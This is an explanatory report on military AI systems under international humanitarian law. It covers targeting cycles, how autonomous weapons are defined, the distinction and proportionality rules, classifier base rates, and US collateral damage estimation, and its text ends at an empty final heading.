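# Military AI systems: protecting civilians, controlling escalation and keeping human control

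## What military AI systems do and what the law of war asks of their users

Military AI systems are computer systems that armed forces use to find targets, advise commanders and, in some weapons, choose what to strike. Some of these weapons are decades old. The best-known example, as Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an operator. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Many newer tools only advise. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), American forces reportedly used a platform that included a language model (a program that reads and writes text) to identify priority targets in the US-led air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February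 2026.

For about a decade, governments argued mainly over autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and strike targets without further human intervention. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the debate has widened since 2023 to include decision-support systems, software that gathers data, proposes targets or recommends actions to a person who decides. Reports from Gaza and Ukraine were a major reason for this. International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, already applies to both kinds of system. According to bdnews24 (2026), Russia and the United States are among the states that think existing law is sufficient and oppose a new treaty on autonomous weapons, while others want new binding rules.

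### One targeting cycle

Armed forces usually choose targets in stages. Sari describes NATO's procedure as a series of political, military and legal filters that narrow a large pool of candidates to a short list. This report uses five steps (find, identify, decide, strike and assess) to simplify the official procedure, which has more phases.

Suppose a force wants to disable an enemy air-defence radar mounted on a truck. It first has to find the radar. Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, runs image-recognition software over video, satellite pictures and other intelligence to detect, classify and track objects. Machine learning (software that derives its rules from examples) suits this task particularly well because there is more data to search than analysts could get through.

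The next step is identification, such as establishing whether a shape in an image is a radar, whose it is and what it does. Software can compare an object's physical or electronic signature with those of known equipment, or check one source against another. Israel's Habsora system, also known as the Gospel, reportedly cross-checks sources, for instance by confirming that a flagged telephone is at a particular address before it alerts an analyst. Sari writes that judging whether a piece of intelligence is credible has been harder to automate because the judgement is qualitative.

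In a planned operation, staff first check that the target is lawful and that their own rules of engagement allow the strike. They then put it on one of three lists: targets cleared for attack, restricted targets, and places that nobody may hit. After that, they rank the cleared targets and match weapons to them. Software also makes proposals at this stage, and in Iran the American platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, reportedly helped to choose munitions as well as targets. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). This figure measures the labour saved, but not whether the small team's targets were correct as often as the large team's.

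Before anyone fires, the crew must confirm that the object is the one on the list, a check known as positive identification. Once the weapon is fired, software may steer it, keep it fixed on the target or, in an autonomous weapon, pick the target. Afterwards someone assesses the damage and considers a second strike. An article from Georgia Tech (2026) attributes the American military's use of AI throughout this cycle, from gathering intelligence to assessing bomb damage, to decades of refining the procedures themselves through trial and error. The Phalanx gun does its own assessment because there is no time to wait for an analyst if it misses a missile.

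Targets that turn up unexpectedly go through a shortened version of the same steps, sometimes with a less detailed target file. Automation is now used at every stage of both versions, but only piecemeal. Sari knows of no system that runs the whole of target selection, even at a headquarters, where computing power and data are most plentiful.

### Which systems count as autonomous weapons

A decision-support system produces an assessment or a recommendation, and a person makes at least one decision between that output and any use of force. An autonomous weapon goes from its output to the use of force without a human decision in between. According to a blog post from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and develops the law of war, a misidentification by an autonomous weapon does harm directly, while one by a decision-support system does harm indirectly, because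 a person has to act on it first. How often that person catches the error is an empirical question.

Many weapons contain automation but fall into neither group. A drone may fly itself to an area and avoid obstacles on the way while a person chooses what it attacks. Under the definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a weapon is not an autonomous weapon merely because it can navigate by itself or lock on to a target that the user has already picked.

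The difference between a weapon whose user selects the target and one that finds its own can be small, as two weapons used against truck-mounted radars show. Both home in on radar emissions. A pilot who fires the American HARM missile at a particular radar has selected the target, and the missile's sensor only improves the aim. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles an area looking for a target. Its operator launches it into a defined area, where it compares any signal it detects with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without further human confirmation. The operator has therefore chosen only a category of target, and the Harpy finds the individual radar. Sari observes that a homing missile starts to become the same kind of weapon if its crew fires it with settings wide enough that it may hit any radar of a given class within a search area.

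Diplomats have tried to define this boundary in negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty framework that works by consensus. Its expert group calls these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems. On 4 September 2026, the group's chair explained the working text, according to a United Nations transcript. The chair said that people have chosen the target if the attackers themselves have identified a particular enemy formation, but not if the system determines which objects to strike within a class of targets. The chair added that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for.

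Some weapons are hard to classify as autonomous or not. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) discusses "last mile targeting", in which software takes over the final approach for a weapon that has lost contact with its operator. The software is carrying out a human choice if the operator had already marked one vehicle, but it is selecting the target itself if it may switch to another vehicle of the same type. The Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026, detects and tracks drones and aims a firearm at them automatically. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* classes it as an autonomous weapon, but that depends on whether a person still has to fire it.

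### What happens after activation

Activation is the last thing a person does before an autonomous weapon can strike by itself. The weapon's sensors then measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals around it. The weapon compares these readings with a target profile, the set of readings that triggers a strike. The Harpy's profile is a library of radar signals. Other weapons might use the outline and infrared signature of a type of tank, or an object's speed and direction.

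An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile. The user knows what kind of thing it will attack, and roughly where and when, but not which object will trigger the strike or the exact time and place. Someone who fires a rifle at a person may miss or be wrong about who that person is, but they have chosen an individual target, which the user of an autonomous weapon has not. Because the profile describes a target only by its sensor readings, anything that gives the same readings will also trigger a strike.

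None of this requires AI. A mine works this way with a mechanical fuse. The soldier who lays the mine activates it, the fuse senses pressure, and the profile is anything heavy enough to set it off. A farmer's tractor may fit that profile as well as an army truck does. Ship-defence guns such as the Phalanx follow the same sequence using radar and fixed rules. Machine learning can let a weapon recognise more kinds of objects, but it can also make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

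Opinions differ on whether mines are autonomous weapons. The ICRC counts them as unsophisticated ones because they apply force in response to their surroundings without further human action. Sari objects that a mine merely reacts, without comparing or choosing anything. The United States would also leave mines out of the CCW talks on autonomous weapons because another protocol to the same convention already regulates them. The dispute is mostly about what a future treaty should cover. Both sides agree that mines are set off by their surroundings, which is why users do not know what will be struck.

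### How forces have used them so far

Autonomous weapons other than mines have typically targeted missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. The ICRC reports that most of these weapons operate only where there are no civilians, or where barriers keep civilians out. Many stay fixed in one place, and a human operator watches nearly all of them in real time and can call off an attack.

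The choice of targets matters because a target's status can change between the weapon's activation and its strike. A warship's status is very unlikely to change, because it is a military objective by nature, meaning that what it is makes an effective contribution to military action, so that destroying it offers a definite advantage. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that has carried soldiers, which can go back to carrying passengers before the weapon reaches it. Forces used mines far more freely, without such limits on targets, and the harm to civilians led many states to ban anti-personnel mines.

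The ICRC sees four trends moving practice away from the old pattern. Armed forces are building AI into targeting, developing swarms of drones that coordinate with one another, giving weapons more autonomy in general, and using them against more kinds of targets and in more situations, notably by attacking with loitering munitions. Human Rights Watch reports that target-recognition and guidance software has already lowered the barriers to using lethal force in Ukraine.

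The best-known possible departure from past practice was in Libya. A United Nations panel described the Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions reportedly used against retreating forces there in March 2020 as having a true "fire, forget and find" capability. If the weapons did find their own targets, this was autonomous force against people on the move, which is very different from the use of a gun on a ship's deck. But a description of a weapon's capability is weaker evidence than a record of how it was used. Sari adds that the panel's account, even taken at face value, does not establish that the weapons carried out the earlier stages of targeting on board.

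### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about these systems use three labels for the human role. A person "in the loop" must approve each strike. A person "on the loop" supervises a system that acts by itself and can stop it. When people are "out of the loop", nobody can intervene between activation and strike.

Decision-support systems keep a person in the loop by definition. In a March 2026 post quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Admiral Brad Cooper said of American practice that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot". A Phalanx with a crew watching has people on the loop, but it is still an autonomous weapon because it does not need their approval to fire. With a mine, people are out of the loop. Some weapons have an autonomous mode alongside others, so switching modes can change their category.

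These labels describe a person's role but very little of what that person can achieve in it. An operator on the loop of a gun that fires within seconds can veto its action but has hardly any time to do so. An analyst who approves one machine suggestion after another without checking them is still in the loop. Governments and lawyers disagree about how much more than a person in the loop is needed for human control.

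### Whom the law binds, and what it asks

IHL binds all parties to an armed conflict, both states and non-state armed groups, regardless of who started it. Its core treaties are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I of 1977, which contains the main rules on attacks. Some military powers have not joined the Protocol, including Turkey, a leading maker of drones, which reminded the CCW group of this in September 2026. Customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as binding, applies many of the same rules to those outside the Protocol, though states disagree over how many.

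States and armed groups can act only through people, so in practice the duties under IHL fall on the commanders and soldiers who plan, order or carry out attacks. A machine has no such duties and cannot break the law. The ICRC therefore concludes that people must judge whether an attack is lawful, even if machines perform technical tasks. JURIST quotes the legal scholar Tim McFarland as a more permissive voice, who finds no rules that necessarily rule out "a degree of reliance on machines". Both statements can be true, and the disagreement is over how much reliance the law allows.

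Most of the rules apply to "attacks", which the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Shooting down an incoming missile therefore counts as an attack. It is less obvious when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC says it begins when the user activates the weapon, since that is the last point at which a person can make the judgements the law requires. Sari disagrees about one of those judgements, checking that the target is lawful. In Sari's view, this duty concerns the actual object struck, so the user cannot fully meet it until the weapon has found that object.

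The law of war protects civilians mainly through three rules. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those responsible to do what is feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

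An attack can satisfy all three and still escalate a war. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that a party to it regards as significant. For example, destroying an early-warning radar on an empty hillside may break no rule of IHL, because the radar is a military objective with no civilians near it. But the government that loses the radar may conclude that a much bigger attack is coming.

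## Distinction: telling lawful targets from civilians

The radar on the empty hillside is also an easy case for the rule of distinction, because few other things resemble it. The rule is harder to apply when an object's status depends on what somebody is doing with it, and harder still when the possible target is a person.

### The rule, and what to do in doubt

Article 48 of Additional Protocol I sets out the basic rule of distinction. Article 51 applies it to attacks on people and Article 52 to attacks on objects. Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks not directed at a specific military objective and attacks using weapons that cannot be directed at one. The ICRC considers all these rules customary law as well.

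The Protocol defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to a few other categories of fighter, and a civilian object as anything that is not a military objective. Sari concludes that attackers should begin by asking whether a target is military, since there is no separate list of civilian features to check it against.

If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52 similarly requires the attacker to presume, in case of doubt, that objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, are not contributing to military action.

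Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status. *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (Mina Radončić and Ash Stanley-Ryan, Lieber Institute, 2025) finds that states generally accept the presumption as customary law but disagree about its scope. Sari lists some of the national standards. Britain applies the presumption only if the doubt is "substantial". Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires an honest belief based on more than "mere speculation".

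The American position has also changed. An earlier edition of the US Defense Department's law of war manual denied that the presumption was customary law, according to the Lieber Institute article. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* reports that a July 2023 revision reversed this position and added a section on verifying targets. Critics thought the new text went further than customary law and could severely constrain American forces.

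Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold of certainty, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on what the attack would gain and how much harm a misidentification would do. A commander can apply this sliding standard case by case, but the designer of an autonomous weapon has to turn it into numbers beforehand.

### Military by nature, or by location, purpose or use

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

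Tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars are military objectives by nature. A hill can become one by location. Purpose means intended future use, as with a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, and use means current function, as with a school that houses troops. When the troops move out, the school is a civilian object again, although the building looks the same.

Even equipment that is military by nature has to pass the second part of the test. A burnt-out tank still has the outline of a tank, but an attacker gains nothing by attacking it. Recognising a type of object is therefore not enough to show that a particular one is a lawful target. Sari gives the example of mobile rocket launchers. They are military as a class, but knowing this is not enough to determine whether the object a sensor has just found is a launcher or a lorry.

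International judges have also looked at individual targets. In the 2005 *Strugar* case, over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the defence asserted that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The judges found this insufficient because no credible intelligence supported treating the specific target as military.

The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, partly because the status of such objects changes less and they are easier to recognise. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature and shape of a type of military submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one that targets utility trucks carrying soldiers may well strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Targets that are military by purpose are especially unsuitable, because someone has to work out what the enemy intends to do with them.

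This restriction would hinder an army most when its enemy travels in ordinary vehicles. Those vehicles would still be lawful targets while they carried troops, but a person would have to select each one.

### Why a person's status is harder to sense

Attackers may target combatants, except those who are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight because of wounds, sickness or surrender. They may also target civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, for as long as they do so. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* explains that these people remain civilians but temporarily lose their protection. A person can therefore go from being a lawful target to being a protected civilian within a day, without changing clothes.

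There is no single agreed way to surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among the states that interpret a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States interpret it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle to raise both hands may move much like one about to shoulder it and fire. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently in pain or crawl towards the enemy for medical help. A sensor might register the crawling as an advance.

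Whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities can depend entirely on motive, which video may not show. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell for personal gain keeps protection from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy does not.

Carrying a weapon does not prove that someone is a lawful target either. The Lieber Institute article points out that governments at war sometimes loosen their firearms laws or encourage people to form community defence groups, so a civilian may own a rifle without joining the fighting. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein wrote that enemy soldiers can hardly be blamed for misreading such a person and firing. Michael Schmitt goes further and would let attackers presume participation when a civilian's conduct is doubtful, partly because the civilian chose to create the doubt. Nils Melzer, who supports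 the more protective view, replies that doubt often comes from where people happen to be, for example when they approach a checkpoint.

### What a classifier measures and what it has to infer

A classifier is software that sorts what a sensor detects into categories. It calculates how closely the sensor's readings match a stored signature or the examples it learned from. Anything else about the object has to be inferred, including who owns it, what it is doing and whether attacking it would be lawful.

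Some weapons have to infer little from what they measure. The Harpy recognises hostile radars by their emissions, and Sari notes that this feature defines its category of targets. Sari contrasts it with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that learns what types of target look like. If such a bomb searched an area for artillery by itself, it would have to rely on visual features that usually go with artillery. Its reliability would depend on how closely those features correspond to what makes the target lawful.

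*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025) shows how distinction can go wrong. The researchers, who work for the German sensor manufacturer Hensoldt and the Fraunhofer research organisation, gave a picture of a whaling ship to a classifier that had learned 20 classes of vessel from a database of fighting ships. Its highest score was 28% for a training ship, which they regard as a fairly civilian class, followed by 20% for a military patrol boat.

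To find out why, they used a method that hides random parts of the picture and records how the scores change. The ship's rigging had raised the civilian score, and its harpoon had raised the military score. They chose the picture to illustrate an ambiguous case, so it does not show how often such errors happen, but it shows a classifier giving weight to a real feature, the harpoon, without the information about whaling that explains why it is there.

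The same white paper describes an imagined scenario in which software detects, with high confidence, a group of people moving near a military camp. The software cannot tell whether they are playing or running, and it cannot rule out digging. Close-up cameras then show that they are children playing. Detecting movement is easier than working out what people are doing, but judging whether they are a threat depends on the latter.

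### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a fairly good classifier detects 95% of lawful targets and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. How often its alarms are right also depends on what share of the objects in view are lawful targets.

Take 10,000 objects in a city, of which 100 are lawful targets. The classifier flags 95 of those 100. It also flags 2% of the other 9,900 objects, which is 198. Of its 293 alarms, only 95 are right, or about 32%. If *p* is the share of objects that are lawful targets, the general formula is:

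share of alarms that are right = 0.95*p* ÷ (0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*))

The table applies it to the same classifier in different settings.

| Lawful targets among 10,000 objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 (1 in 100) | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1,000 (10 in 100) | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 5,000 (50 in 100) | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 9,000 (90 in 100) | 8,550 | 20 | 99.8% |

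Improving the sensor so that the classifier detected every lawful target in the city would raise the share of correct alarms only from 32% to 34%. For 99% of alarms there to be correct, the rate of false flags would have to fall from 2% to about 0.01%, or one object in 10,000. In a setting where nine objects in ten are lawful targets, more than 99% of alarms would be correct even with the unimproved classifier.

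The setting therefore matters as much as the sensor, and a detection rate means little unless the developer also says where the system will operate. Commanders have much of the control here because they choose where and for how long to use the weapon. GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, ranks three settings similarly, with demilitarised zones the simplest because civilians should be absent, front lines harder, and cities the hardest.

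The real difference between settings is probably larger than the table shows. The table uses a false-flag rate of 2% throughout, but a city contains many more things that resemble military vehicles than the open sea does. A false alarm is also more likely to harm civilians in a city, where the weapon may hit a bus, than in an empty desert, where it may hit a rock.

The same classifier could still be very useful for searching. In the city it narrows 10,000 objects to 293, including 95 of the 100 targets, which would save analysts a lot of work if they checked every alarm properly. An autonomous weapon that fired at all 293 would strike about two objects that were not targets for every target it struck.

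### The case against autonomous weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those that someone designs or uses to attack people directly. Its argument from the rule of distinction goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody chooses the individual target after activation, so the user must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful.
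2. The user can do this only if the legal classification of the targets is likely to stay the same from activation to strike.
3. A person's classification can change within seconds, and the signs of a change are too varied to write into a target profile.
4. It is therefore hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using such weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

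The ICRC adds that weapons unable to recognise surrender or wounds could leave no survivors if an army used them in large numbers. This could violate the separate ban on denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that nobody will be spared. The ICRC also cites anti-personnel mines, whose harm states first tried to limit with fences, monitoring and time limits before most decided that only a ban would work. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons is still only a proposal, and a UN conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

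The first premise conflicts with Sari's view that nobody can fully verify a target until the weapon has found it. If only people may verify targets, and they must finish before launch, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. The ICRC does not accept that conclusion, since it would permit some autonomous weapons against military equipment. Sari would let the machine complete the verification, provided it can meet the standard the law sets for people.

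This is a good objection to a general rule against delegating legal judgements to machines. It is a much weaker defence of anti-personnel weapons, because it allows a machine to verify targets only if it can do so well enough. Both of Sari's detailed examples are weapons that attack equipment. Sari also holds that, other things being equal, people must verify a target themselves if they could feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine.

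A second objection is that a target's classification need not stay stable if the weapon can detect a change. The Harpy, for instance, aborts its attack if the radar it is targeting stops transmitting. A weapon that is active for only a few seconds also leaves less time for a change. But a weapon that targets people would need a sensor reading that reliably changes when someone surrenders or is too badly hurt to fight. Armies could agree on an electronic signal for surrender, but an unconscious soldier could not send it, and an enemy could fake it.

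Sari cites the lawyer Diego Mauri, who regards the argument from changing status as "ultimately" a technological objection that progress in machine learning may overcome. Better sensors and machine learning may come to recognise some signs of injury, such as a person lying motionless, and the most common gestures of surrender. They are less likely to identify motives, because a sharper picture of the civilian stealing weapons would not show what the weapons are for. People cannot see motives either, but they can question someone or draw on other knowledge of the person and the place.

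Using the weapons only where there are no civilians would remove another part of the problem. South Korea has a sentry robot, the SGR-A1, in the demilitarised zone on its border with the North, although GIGA describes its level of autonomy as unclear. A person walking across such a zone is unlikely to be a farmer, so there should be few mistakes about civilian status. But that person might be a soldier coming to surrender, and a front line without civilians would still have many wounded soldiers.

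Supporters of these weapons say they should be compared with human soldiers, who also shoot the wrong people. GIGA reports their argument that machines could reduce atrocities because stress does not impair their decisions. The argument is stronger because a machine has no life to protect. Dinstein excuses a soldier who fires at an armed civilian partly because of the danger to that soldier, whereas a commander could set a machine to wait until a person actually fires.

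Soldiers may also do better than machines, because they can shout a warning or notice that a man with a rifle is guarding sheep. Weapons running the same software are likely to make the same mistake, whereas soldiers may judge the same gesture differently from one another. Settling the matter would require measuring how often soldiers and machines wrongly attack protected people in the same situations, including surrender and injury. An average across all targets would not be enough, because a machine could score well while failing to recognise nearly every surrender.

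The distinction between people and equipment is also less clear than the proposal implies. A tank has a crew who may want to surrender, and a weapon that recognises only the tank's outline will not detect that. The ICRC can answer that a tank is much easier to identify than a combatant and rarely has civilians inside. This is a good reason to treat the two kinds of target differently, but the difference is one of degree.

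The argument is most convincing for cities and fluid front lines, where people's status changes often and sensors would miss many of the signs. It does not prove that every use would be unlawful, and the ICRC does not claim it does. The case for a complete ban therefore also depends on a prediction about what armies would do if the law allowed exceptions. A ban would give up some military value for a modest gain in protection if armies kept such weapons in places like closed border strips. But if they gradually moved them into towns, as the history of mines gives some reason to fear, a simple ban would be safer than a rule with exceptions.

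### What a system can do with doubt

A weapon or decision-support system will often encounter objects it cannot classify confidently. Its designers can set a confidence threshold below which it does not fire, make it abstain whenever certain warning signs appear, or have it refer the case to a person. Each of these measures can protect civilians but also has a military disadvantage.

Sari argues that a firing threshold can put the presumption of civilian status into practice, because a weapon that holds fire when its confidence is too low is treating the object as civilian. But a stricter threshold also makes the weapon miss more lawful targets. Suppose it cuts the false-flag rate in the city from 2% to 0.1%, but also cuts detection from 95% to 70%. About 88% of alarms would then be right, up from 32%. However, the weapon would miss 30 of the 100 lawful targets, up from five, and some of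 those 30 might go on to kill the attacker's own soldiers.

Choosing the threshold is hard because a classifier's score is not necessarily the probability that the target is lawful. In the original city example, an alarm is right only 32% of the time, so firing on the alarm alone would not meet even Norway's standard of "more likely than not". The same alarm would easily meet that standard where 90 objects in 100 are lawful targets. A threshold that gives "reasonable certainty" at sea may therefore be far too low in a town, so the user would have to adjust it for each setting.

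A blunter method is to make the weapon abstain, for example by programming it to break off whenever it detects anything near the target that might be a civilian. This is technically easier, since the weapon only has to recognise that a civilian may be present, not determine whether one is. But Sari notes that it would severely limit the weapon's usefulness. Avoiding every civilian object would be harder than not endangering people, because most places where people fight contain buildings, roads or crops. An enemy who learned the rule could also protect its tanks by parking them beside houses.

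Referral works best when the person has knowledge that the machine lacks. In the whaling-ship scenario, Anneken and colleagues imagine the classifier assisting a submarine officer. It alerts the officer that the ship's class is uncertain and shows which parts of the image drove the scores. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon, and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

The submarine's officer was on the same vessel as the sensor and had time to look. Someone supervising a distant weapon would need a communications link that the enemy had not jammed and enough sensor data to make a judgment. Even with both, Sari expects that bringing people back in at this stage would almost certainly slow the attack. For a gun defending a ship against missiles, the delay could mean losing the ship. Referring the decision to a person also protects nobody if that person simply approves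 what the machine suggests.

Designers can combine these methods, so that a weapon fires at objects with high scores, refers those with middling scores to a person and ignores the rest. They must then decide what the weapon does with the middling cases if its link to that person fails. If it holds its fire, an enemy can protect doubtful targets by jamming the link. If it fires, it will strike objects that its designers thought a person should check.

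## Proportionality: weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Even when an attacker is certain that a target is lawful, there may be civilians next to it. An attack that will kill some of them can still be lawful, but the law of war forbids it if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, so somebody has to compare the two.

### The rule, term by term

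Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I sets out the proportionality rule. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must not launch it if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive relative to the military advantage, and they must cancel or suspend it if it later becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive.

The word "expected" means that the law judges attackers on what they could foresee, not on the outcome. In the 2003 *Galić* case, about the siege of Sarajevo, international judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. An attack's death toll, whether zero or high, therefore does not by itself show whether the attack was lawful.

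An American strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how far civilian harm can exceed what the attacker expected. The bomb was meant for two snipers, but it also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. According to Defense Daily, the strike did not break the Protocol's rule. That is right only if the attackers had done what they feasibly could to find out who was inside. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the information available before the strike was contradictory about whether the risk to civilians was high.

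"Incidental" harm is a side effect of attacking a lawful target. The rule of distinction forbids attacks that target civilians, whatever the military advantage. The ICRC includes indirect harm that attackers could reasonably foresee, however distant or delayed. For example, if a strike on a power station cuts power to a hospital, the deaths of patients a week later may count.

A "concrete and direct" military advantage has to be substantial and fairly close at hand, which excludes speculative gains such as a vague hope of shortening the war. Disabling a radar an hour before a raid qualifies. The advantage of destroying an object also changes as the war does. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage when it is the enemy's only way across a river, but very little once the enemy has retreated.

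The Protocol does not define "excessive" or give a ratio of lives to advantage. The same number of expected deaths can be excessive for one target and acceptable for another.

### How American planners estimate civilian harm

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out how US forces estimated incidental harm, which soldiers call collateral damage. A classified edition has since replaced it, so some details will have changed.

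The analyst first confirms that someone has positively identified the target and that it is a valid one. The analyst then draws a hazard area around it, using a radius from a table, and looks for civilians and civilian buildings inside. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can usually stop. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level, which brings in more information and usually more restrictions on the weapon:

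1. Level 1 uses one radius wide enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory.
2. Level 2 uses a radius for precision-guided weapons.
3. Level 3 uses the radius of the particular warhead, given how its fuze is set.
4. Level 4 takes account of how well nearby buildings resist blast. Air-dropped bombs must generally explode underground or inside the target building, so that the earth or walls absorb the fragments.
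5. Level 5 estimates the number of civilian casualties.

The radius combines the reach of the weapon's effects with its likely aiming error. People outside it can still be hurt. For the first three levels, the tables use a radius at which someone standing in the open has just under a 10% chance of being seriously wounded.

At Level 5, the analyst measures the floor area inside the radius and looks up how many people such a building usually holds. The tables give separate figures for homes, schools, hospitals and other uses, by day, by night and during special events. The analyst then multiplies by a casualty factor, which is 1 for people outdoors or in buildings close to the explosion and 0.25 for those in buildings towards the edge of the hazard area:

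casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

Suppose that 3,000 square feet of a block of flats lie near the edge of the hazard area, where the casualty factor is 0.25. If the table gives eight people per 1,000 square feet at night, the estimate is 3 × 8 × 0.25, or six casualties. If it gives four by day, the estimate is three. If the explosion were close enough to raise the factor to 1, the night estimate would be 24, even with the same area affected.

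The estimate excludes passers-by whose presence nobody can predict, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions such as the one in Mosul. It also relies on the target being correctly identified, although a footnote in the instruction says that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn planners never to present the estimate as a precise casualty count.

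The accuracy of the estimates is unclear. Marc Garlasco, a former targeting official who now advises the Dutch organisation PAX, told Defense Daily that planners for the 2003 Iraq war used old census figures and that the Pentagon does not check predicted deaths against actual ones. A Pentagon spokesman said that isolating the effect of one tool in statistics is generally not practical. Larry Lewis of the research group CNA strongly disagreed, saying such statistics are needed because predicted and actual harm differ. Without them, a commander cannot know whether the estimates are usually too high or too low, or by how much.

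### What a casualty cut-off decides

The 2015 method compared the Level 5 estimate of civilian casualties with a threshold called the non-combatant casualty value, which was set in the rules for each operation. If the estimate exceeded the threshold, the defense secretary or the president decided whether to approve the strike, unless they had delegated that decision.

With a cut-off of five expected casualties, planners could attack the target beside the block of flats by day, when they expected three, but would need higher approval at night, when they expected six. With a cut-off of two, they would need higher approval at any hour. Changing the cut-off changes who decides, but not the harm, the advantage or whether the strike is lawful.

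The casualty formula has no term for military advantage. It gives the same estimate of six casualties whether the target is a lorry carrying blankets for soldiers or a missile launcher about to fire on a city. Three expected deaths could be excessive for the lorry even though they are under the cut-off, while six might not be excessive for the launcher. The instruction says the method neither limits nor increases anyone's obligations under the law of war. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), similarly presents its method as a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework.

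Cut-offs can still reflect a rough judgement of advantage if commanders set them by type of target. Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that the cut-off was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. The cut-offs that Israeli forces reportedly used in Gaza also rose with the target's rank.

Gersten traces the American numbers to 7 October 2001, when a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar with four other people. A military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the other four were not civilians. US Central Command then worked out limits in advance, partly so that commanders could answer such objections quickly. In the later campaign against Islamic State, Gersten sometimes asked the head of Central Command for authority to go up to 15, and recalls getting it "100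 times out of 100". This is one officer's memory, and the requests may all have been sound, but it suggests that referring a decision to a more senior commander does not guarantee much extra scrutiny.

The Pentagon says it stopped using the values in 2018 because they were neither effective nor useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argues that they at least forced commanders to discuss what harm was acceptable. Chris Woods of Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, sees strong evidence that lower values led to less harm. The fighting may also have been lighter when the values were low, so it is hard to tell how much the values themselves reduced harm.

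Such limits are policy, and they can be stricter than the law. In Savage's *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, the Pentagon says its standards for reducing the risk to civilians are often stricter than the law requires. A government can also remove these limits without changing the law. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended a civilian-harm reduction programme in 2025 and, according to current and former national security personnel, lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the backlash had raised the prospect of partially restoring the programme.

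### Two strikes with the same expected harm

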